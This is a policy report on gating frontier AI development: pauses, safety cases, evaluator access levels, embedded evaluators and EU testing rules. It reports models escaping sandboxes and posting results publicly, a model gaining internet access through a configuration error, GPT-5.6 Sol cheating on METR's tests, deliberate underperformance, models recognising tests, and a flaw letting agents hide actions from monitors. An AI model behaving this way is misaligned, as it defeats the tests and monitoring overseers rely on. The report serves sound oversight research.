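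In its account of the review, Anthropic doesn't say which results would have kept the model out of use or what it would have done if a test had failed to finish. The review was still a useful gate against an obviously dangerous model. Anthropic plans to repeat it, after trial runs on earlier snapshots and with more tests inside real coding tools. Extending the review from one day to a week would help detect rare behaviours but would not expose the model to the variety of ordinary use.

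OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained to work alone for long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that tests before deployment had missed. In one, the model got out of its isolated environment and posted its results publicly, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. Because access was limited and monitored, OpenAI could pause access, build new tests from the failures and add monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. In replays of a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor.

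Both cases support opening the gate in stages. For example, a developer could give a model to 20 employees, then 200, then everyone, using what monitoring has found to decide whether to expand access each time. This works only if monitoring finds problems before the next stage starts. In July, OpenAI took a week to discover the Hugging Face breach, and a staged rollout might have reached its next stage by then.

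### OpenAI's pauses and the Astra models

OpenAI stopped or held back work several times in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What it required before going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | A security check of each type of work |
| Summer, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
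| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | New safety and security requirements |
| From 7 August | Astra work in environments below the new security standard | A move to more secure environments |
| September, until 1 October | Training of its most capable models | Additional safeguards and no internet access |
| Still in November | GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards |

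The first pauses were reactions to an incident, but the restrictions on Astra in August came closer to a gate fixed in advance. OpenAI's framework required the company to slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in September, it restricted the advanced cyber functions instead of withholding the whole model. This was less disruptive, but OpenAI warned that its safeguards might still interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that did not appear to involve security. If that happened, a ChatGPT user might have to review an action before the model continued, and a task run through the API would stop.

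OpenAI also added gates inside the company. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) described a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment of Astra. OpenAI wrote in November that its internal safety advisory group "may" review decisions to move a model to the next stage, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves unclear which decisions the group must review.

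The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

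OpenAI thus chose when to stop, set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. It delayed its own training and held back a model it could have sold, which is good evidence that it was willing to stop in 2026. But outsiders mostly have to trust its judgement that it was safe to start again.

### Safety cases before training continues

A gate before further training needs evidence about a model that will change as soon as training resumes. One proposal is to require a safety case, a written argument of the kind METR's template calls for before a developer scales up. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

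On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, making AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

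The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommended that developers track whether a model recognises tests and set levels of recognition that would block further work. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter and use monitoring that automatically pauses a run before it causes harm.

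The level for recognising tests is the most useful of these for a gate, because it can show when other evidence has become unreliable. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good results tell evaluators little about its behaviour in use. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Given its other evidence, Anthropic judged this low enough to rely on its overall picture of the model. Another company might set a different level, so developers should choose theirs before they see the result.

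### Anthropic's changed pledge

METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy among those with conditions for halting development. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, removed the company's unconditional pledge to pause if safeguards were missing. Anthropic previously had to decide which fixed set of protections each model required. It must still address whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds, but it now gives more weight to an overall judgement of risk. The policy still calls for evidence and names a decision-maker.

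Competition is the main argument for the change. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful companies may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. GovAI's defence, that honesty about constraints is better than a promise a company won't keep, also applies here.

The argument against the change is that a company most needs a fixed rule when stopping is expensive. Its leaders then face pressure from investors, customers and rivals, and can probably find reasons to see the risk as acceptable. An unconditional pledge takes that decision away from them, provided they can't easily rewrite it.

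Anthropic has shown restraint since the change. It withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, but said this did not stem from its policy. It paused general releases of new advanced models in November and delayed the pre-training of new ones by six weeks. Anthropic said the delay had nothing to do with any security incident, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). These decisions weaken the fear that the company would never stop without a pledge. But outsiders could not have predicted them from the policy, so a government or a rival company could not have planned around them.

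A shared gate would reduce the competitive problem. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed common capability thresholds. Before its models crossed each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

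OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so it could understate the progress of a model such as GPT-5. OpenAI's published perplexity figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal would be stronger if the other evaluations could close the gate regardless of the perplexity result.

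### When the test yields no robust number

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how a gate can fail even when the developer and the evaluators cooperate. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it found hidden information about the tests that would check its work. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

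| How METR counted attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The standard method counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate the model because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The test suite was also near the limit of what it could measure, because only five of its 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

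The choice of method affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview at 11.3 hours. It would have been far ahead of both at 270 hours.

Whether the result is inconclusive depends on the threshold. If a gate requires stronger safeguards at 4 hours, the model has clearly crossed that threshold however METR treats the cheating, because both confidence intervals lie above it. If the threshold is 50 hours, the model passes under the standard method, the result is unclear when METR leaves out the cheating, and the model fails when cheating counts as success. The test suite has too few long tasks to support a gate at 50 hours, even for a model that doesn't cheat.

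If a missing result counts as a pass, a developer benefits when its model cheats or its tests break. But if it counts as a failure, a harmless model could be held up for months because nobody has built a better test, since long tasks are expensive to create and check.

METR instead relied on further benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, could not fully automate AI research, and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was reasonable because that threshold is probably far above what any model could do in June. The same evidence would be much weaker for a model close to a threshold, since the developer supplied the scores and a trend can't reveal a sudden jump.

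METR's conclusion also could not serve as a binding gate. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the publication, although METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A model that cheats by finding flaws in its test environment has shown some of the skill it would need to escape from one, so a high cheating rate should lead to stricter containment even if the model's time horizon is unknown. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer should therefore not relax a gate only because the cheating rate has fallen.

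A gate can include a rule for unclear results, set before anyone runs the test. The evaluators would choose a main scoring method and also calculate the result in other reasonable ways. If the estimates fall on different sides of the threshold, the result is void, and the developer must apply the safeguards for a model above the threshold while the evaluators fix the test and run it again.

In the meantime, the steps a developer may take should depend on whether it can undo them. Monitored use by a few employees could continue, since the developer can stop it quickly. A public release should wait for other strong evidence, and publishing the weights should wait for a valid result. OpenAI handled its inconclusive first results on Astra similarly.

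A developer could abuse this rule by never repairing the test while internal use continues. The gate therefore needs a deadline, after which a void result counts as a failure for internal use too. The deadline would sometimes stop a harmless model, but the developer can usually pay for better tests, while the people a dangerous model might harm cannot obtain the missing evidence.

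## How evaluations change when the developer controls access

Under developer-controlled access, an outside evaluator has only the access to a model that the developer grants. The developer can then influence when the test starts, how thorough it is and what the public learns from it. For example, METR could test GPT-5.6 Sol only because OpenAI gave it access, and it relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI when its own measurement failed.

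### Four ways to reach a model

The developer's control varies with the evaluator's position.

| Situation | When testing can start | What the evaluator can measure | Who can stop the test | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing its own model | At the first checkpoint | Anything the team has the time and skill to measure | The company's leaders | The company |
| Outsider admitted before release | When the developer grants access | Whatever the developer makes available | The developer | Both, under their agreement |
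| Outsider using the public product | On launch day | The model with its safeguards, within usage limits | The developer, by closing the account or retiring the model | The evaluator |
| Outsider with downloadable weights | When the developer publishes the weights | Almost anything about the weights, but not how the developer made them | Nobody, in practice | The evaluator |

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in April, starts using it internally in May and launches it in August. Its staff can test every checkpoint. An invited evaluator might start in July, and other outsiders have to wait until August. Only the staff could produce results in time to affect the decision about internal use, and they work for the company that makes that decision.

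Outsiders who test the public product can publish what they like, but the developer can replace the model at any time, and another team may then be unable to repeat the test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders need continued access to the same version. Continued access lets them replicate results and makes it harder for developers to publish only favourable runs.

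### What a developer can grant

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. They divide model access into three levels.

With black-box access, evaluators send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The developer may also let them read the model's written reasoning, test earlier checkpoints, or turn off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. It may provide a helpful-only version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

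Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. For example, evaluators may see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. They can also fine-tune the model on their own data.

Evaluators with white-box access can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can also define their own fine-tuning objective and use gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the output.

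A developer can give evaluators minimal, substantial or comprehensive information. For training data, it might list the topics it excluded, give the share of the data that could help with weapons, or let evaluators search the data under supervision. For its own tests, it might give a yes-or-no statement about the results, describe its methods, or provide full reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three Access Levels, which they link to the EU Code of Practice's standard of "appropriate" access.

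| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| What evaluators can use | Checkpoints, a helpful-only model, written reasoning, filters on or off | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also activations, gradients and custom training objectives |
| Information | Minimal, except for details of the safeguards | Substantial, including how the developer ran its own tests | Comprehensive, including full internal reports |
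| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a deployment decision that depends on the result |

Even Access Level 1, the lowest, gives outsiders more than they usually get. It includes a helpful-only model and at least 20 business days to work, whereas Charnock and colleagues found that outsiders got inconsistent model access, little information and often only days. They consider Access Level 2 clearly feasible for companies, since developers have already provided fine-tuning and token probabilities in particular cases. Their survey covers only public accounts of access, so some private arrangements may have given outsiders more.

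More access of one kind cannot fully make up for restrictions on another. An evaluator with a complete description of the training data may still miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. Extra information is also of little use without time to read it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

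### How restrictions distort a result

Suppose a model without safeguards takes over AISI's practice network in half of its attempts. If evaluators have only the public version, and it refuses to start four times out of five, the measured success rate falls to 10%. Ten attempts would then all fail about 35% of the time.

Evaluators can count open refusals separately, but they have more trouble telling a lack of skill from a poor effort or an interruption by a filter. If a filter ends the session each time the model writes working attack code, every attempt may stop at about the same step, as if the model couldn't continue. Evaluators can find the real cause by repeating the test with a helpful-only model and the filter off.

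Evaluators face a similar uncertainty when they can't see a model's reasoning. A model might work out the right attack, recognise that it is being tested, and submit a broken version. Evaluators who see only that version would probably record it as an honest mistake. The written reasoning may reveal what happened, but a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its answer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to the model's activations could help evaluators detect deliberate underperformance.

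Evaluators who can't fine-tune the model can't measure what it could do after a little more training. This matters if customers can fine-tune the model through the developer's service, or if a thief could fine-tune a stolen copy. It matters much less for assessing the risk from a criminal who has only the chat product.

Black-box tests also need many attempts to find rare successes. If a model correctly answers a short question about a dangerous procedure once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the correct answer. If they have token probabilities and know the correct answer, they can calculate directly how likely the model is to give it. This is less useful for a 32-step attack, because the model could succeed in a huge number of ways.

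Usage limits can make repeated attempts impossible. Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they often shared a rate-limited connection to the model with other testers. If four groups equally share a connection that handles a million tokens a minute, each group needs nearly seven hours for one attempt at AISI's network with the full budget of 100 million tokens, and almost three days for ten attempts.

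Evaluators who lack information about a model can overestimate or underestimate its capabilities. They overestimate them if they don't know that the training data contained the test answers, and underestimate them if they don't know that the developer plans to launch the model with better tools than theirs. More access can therefore correct false alarms as well as reveal missed risks.

### What a low score is evidence of

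A low score shows that testers with a particular level of access, skill and budget failed to bring out the dangerous ability, which is useful evidence about attackers in the same position. A careful test of the public product with its safeguards on is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer could do at that time, but a poor guide to what a thief could do with the weights or what the model could do inside the company with fewer filters.

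Two evaluations that both find nothing can deserve different amounts of trust, depending on how much access the evaluators had. As an invented example, suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and their tests never give false alarms. If their black-box test would detect the danger 40% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6%. If deeper access raises the detection rate to 90%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%.

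Evaluators need less access to interpret a high score than a low one. If black-box testers watch a model take over a network, that shows the model has the ability, unless it cheated or had already seen the solution. Deep access is therefore most valuable when a developer wants to argue that its model lacks an ability.

### Evidence that deeper access changes findings

Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues for the finding that black-box methods, which test only a model's inputs and outputs, are unreliable for detecting backdoors and jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's refusals). They also cite a 2025 paper by Che and colleagues, in which evaluators tampered with a model's weights or internal states. Such tampering can uncover dangerous abilities that black-box tests miss.

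This evidence supports deeper access but doesn't show how much difference it would make for the most capable models. It comes from open models, and by January 2026 no outside evaluator had publicly tried white-box methods on a closed one. Stephen Casper is also a co-author of the taxonomy, so the two papers are not fully independent. Tampering may also bring out an ability that customers of a hosted model could never reach. That result would matter if the weights were stolen, but it could exaggerate the risk from the product.

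Developers have more practice sharing details of their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, along with known vulnerabilities and the scores the filters assigned to requests, to help them find weaknesses. The scores make the search more efficient. When two versions of a request are both blocked, a tester can still see that the new wording lowered the risk score from 0.9 to 0.6, and keep changing the request in the same direction.

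A recent case concerns access to information. Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

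The difference between "not yet 2" and "roughly 2" matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of the rate of progress as a sign of dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who saw only the public wording would have had much less reason to suspect this.

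METR also interviewed employees and had about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

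In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says the estimate rose from about 1.7 because it now includes recent internal models. The increase is well within the confidence interval, so it alone is weak evidence that access mattered. But Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

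These measure the pace of research, not a dangerous ability. They still matter for deciding when to test, because a developer that underestimates its own pace will schedule the next evaluation too late.

### Attestations in place of information

A developer that won't share its results can make a formal statement about them, called an attestation. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. Charnock and colleagues put attestations in their lowest tier of information about internal tests.

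An attestation takes little effort from the developer and reveals no trade secrets. It also gives the evaluator some protection against a large error. If METR had found that a model completed 20% of a set of tasks, and OpenAI's own team had reached 60%, OpenAI could not honestly have said the results agreed.

But METR could not check the statement by looking at the results. Even a truthful attestation provides no reassurance if both teams made the same mistake. If each had reached 20% because neither used fine-tuning, their results would agree, but both would underestimate the model. An attestation also covers only the questions the evaluator thought to ask.

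An evaluation is more useful if the evaluator can publish the questions that the developer declined to answer. Apollo Research obtained a version of this right in its 2026 agreement with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, the terms that Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

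### Whether evaluators can afford to criticise

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. He attributed short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this arrangement.

An evaluator may soften a conclusion even without an explicit threat, because it worries that the developer will give the next model to someone else. The developer's choice of evaluator can also bias the results, even if every evaluator is honest. If ten groups apply and the developer keeps choosing those with the least sensitive tests, the published findings will be too reassuring.

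Evaluators can also depend on developers financially. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. A full attempt at AISI's network costs an estimated $3,000 to $5,000 in tokens, so 100 attempts would cost $300,000 to $500,000. A small non-profit that had to pay this itself might run far fewer.

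There is good evidence that an evaluator in this position can still criticise a developer. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Five months later, Anthropic nevertheless gave METR the deepest access it has announced for any outside evaluator.

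METR, however, may be unusually well protected against losing access. It is the best-known evaluator in the field, so a company that dropped it after a critical report would attract attention. A smaller group could lose access without anyone outside noticing.

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them what to look for. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties, and such fear would make an evaluator's access less useful whatever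 the reason for the dismissals.

### Why developers limit access, and what might help

Some of the developers' worries about outside access are well founded. An outsider with access to token probabilities may work out a model's size and parts of its design, and one with full access to activations and gradients might recover some of the weights. An evaluator could also misuse a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack, or accidentally leak a list of ways around the safeguards.

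Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work on site, or they can use tools that give deep access to the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can limit each person to the information the task requires, record what they open, and issue accounts that expire automatically. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that can process data without revealing it, might eventually reduce the need for trust. They are cumbersome for now because everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

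Secure interfaces do not fully protect trade secrets, because evaluators can remember what they have seen. A researcher who studies training methods at one company in March and at a competitor in June could pass on an idea without meaning to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. These can reduce the risk, but long cooling-off periods would shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators.

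Publication raises the same concern. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about Anthropic's research speed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work.

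His safety argument is plausible, but it also matches the company's commercial interest, so readers need someone else to judge whether each redaction is necessary. METR has taken on part of this role. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work, and assessed the redactions in the public version (METR, 2026). Readers still had to trust METR, but the review meant they did not have to rely only on Anthropic's judgment.

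Developers also want time to act on findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, especially if the developer continues to use the model in the meantime.

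Supervising evaluators takes staff time as well. A dedicated contact person can reduce the burden, and a common standard can save developers and evaluators from negotiating every term. One standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristic in question. A developer and an evaluator could still disagree about what is sufficient, but they could avoid some disputes by naming an Access Level before the work begins.

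### The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". By December, Anthropic had largely done this with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started a more restricted pilot with four.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives many of the terms. The table compares these terms with those of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, the most detailed of OpenAI's four agreements.

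| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Material it considers too sensitive, or technically infeasible to share |
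| Publication | No veto on findings; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Redaction of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

The largest difference is how freely evaluators can investigate. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

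Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair defence of starting with a pilot. Narrow access can also be enough for a narrow question, such as whether a monitor catches a known kind of misbehaviour. But it is much less suitable for finding problems that neither side has thought of, and finding those was the main attraction of employee-like access.

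The embedded work also has little to do with dangerous-capability evaluations so far. OpenAI's four assessors are mainly studying alignment and monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, which could give an outside group a rare chance to use white-box methods on a closed model. But the analysis is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work.

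Anthropic gives the least access to the evaluator whose work is closest to dangerous capabilities. It is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish, while those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, is in the first. Some control over publication makes sense because details in the review could help someone build a weapon, but Anthropic could make narrow redactions to remove those details without requiring approval for the whole review. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the review is finished.

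METR's November findings on Anthropic's research speed came from work that began before the pledge, under a separate arrangement, but they suggest what embedded evaluators might find. The rights that Anthropic and OpenAI have described allow evaluators to investigate and publish, but not to stop a training run or a release.

### Open weights as the contrast

Evaluators who can download a model's weights avoid most of these problems. They don't need the developer's permission to start, repeat or publish a test. They can turn off refusals through further training, examine every activation and keep the same version indefinitely. If two groups disagree, a third can run both tests on an identical copy.

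Evaluators who have the weights still lack some of what an embedded evaluator could learn, such as a full account of the training data and the developer's internal test results. They also have to pay for the computers that run the model, which a small group may not be able to afford if the model is very large.

The greater drawback is that outsiders who find a dangerous ability a week after release are too late to stop that release. They can still warn defenders and influence the next release, and their methods may work on closed models.

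A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can let outsiders test the model first, and it has fewer reasons than usual to limit their access. For example, it has little reason to hide the architecture from evaluators if it will soon make it public. It is especially important that evaluators can fine-tune the model, since anyone who downloads it will be able to. The developer should still keep the weights on its own servers during the test, because a leak would release the model even if the evaluators found it too dangerous to publish.

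## Government testing before release and duties in law

A government can require a developer to test its models or to let someone else test them. The European Union has written such duties into law. The American and British governments mostly test models by agreement with their developers, although in June 2026 the American government showed that it could also take a model off the market.

### What sets off a test in the European Union

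The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. Because a developer can calculate a run's compute in advance, it may have to send this notice before it has trained the model.

The Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model and reduce its risks, but it leaves most of the timing to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The relevant part is the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators presume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. A company that doesn't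 sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

A signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it releases the model. If a developer decides on 1 March to start a run that will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission by 15 March and confirm its framework by 12 April, perhaps while the model is still in training. No other regime described here involves the authorities so early, though at this point they receive documents rather than test results.

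The experts who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 developers to have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within a few years. They recommended raising the threshold or adding others based on capability. This hardly matters for a frontier model, since even one trained with less compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 may have been, would be far above the threshold. A small model distilled from a large one could fall below it, although the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

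Under the Code, a signatory runs light, mostly automated tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment at certain moments. It chooses the trigger points for the light tests but has to describe and justify them in its framework. The Code suggests basing these on time, training milestones, user access, inference compute and the tools available to the model. A company that used all of these would catch many of the capability gains it would miss by testing only at training milestones.

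### A framework written to the Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's choice of trigger points might look like. METR wrote it in August 2025 for a hypothetical developer and based it mainly on the Code, though it cautions that the example may not comply fully. The imaginary company would run light tests at points such as these:

- at each doubling of effective compute
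- after each post-training phase
- before more teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools or other abilities
- before the model runs significant internal operations
- when it shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

Three points, half of the list, concern what happens inside the company, where the most serious incidents of 2026 began. Their wording also matters, because a test due "after" a training phase can slip by a week without breaking the rule. If the test is due "before" the model gets new tools, the company can't provide them until the test has been run.

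The doubling rule matches OpenAI's 2023 rule. The list sets no maximum interval between tests, so a model that didn't change would get no new test, even after a year of internal use. METR also left a blank where a real company would have to justify its trigger points, for example by explaining why it tests at each doubling and not at each fourfold increase.

The example also ties safeguards to steps that come well before release. One of its risk tiers covers models that succeed half the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. The company would need stronger security before developing such a model, and a safety case approved by a governance board and a third party before using one internally. A company can follow the security rule only by forecasting, because it has to secure the weights before any test can show that the model has reached the tier. The Code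 therefore requires signatories to estimate when they will exceed the highest tier their models have already reached.

### The full assessment before release

At a minimum, a signatory must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the European market. It identifies the risks, analyses each one with evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again.

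The developer must repeat the assessment when something undermines the case for the model's safety, such as further training, a new tool, a larger inference budget, a serious incident or a better evaluation method. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The company in the earlier example would therefore have to reassess its model before releasing the tool for running code on remote computers, provided it admits that the tool makes a material difference.

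For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The Code therefore sets both a milestone and a maximum interval, as only three company policies did in METR's comparison. However, the interval applies only to models already on the market.

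A developer can avoid part of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and nothing else about it may suggest that it is more dangerous. The reference model must either have reached the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full process. On a strict reading, a developer can't compare each snapshot with the last one it exempted, so a series of small gains would eventually require a full assessment.

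Under the Code, evaluation teams must have "adequate" access to the model. Depending on the risk, this may include activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and a helpful-only version, which together come close to the highest Access Level that Charnock and colleagues propose. The teams must also have enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. This is guidance, so a developer could defend a shorter period for a test that its evaluators have used many times, and might have to allow a longer one for a human trial.

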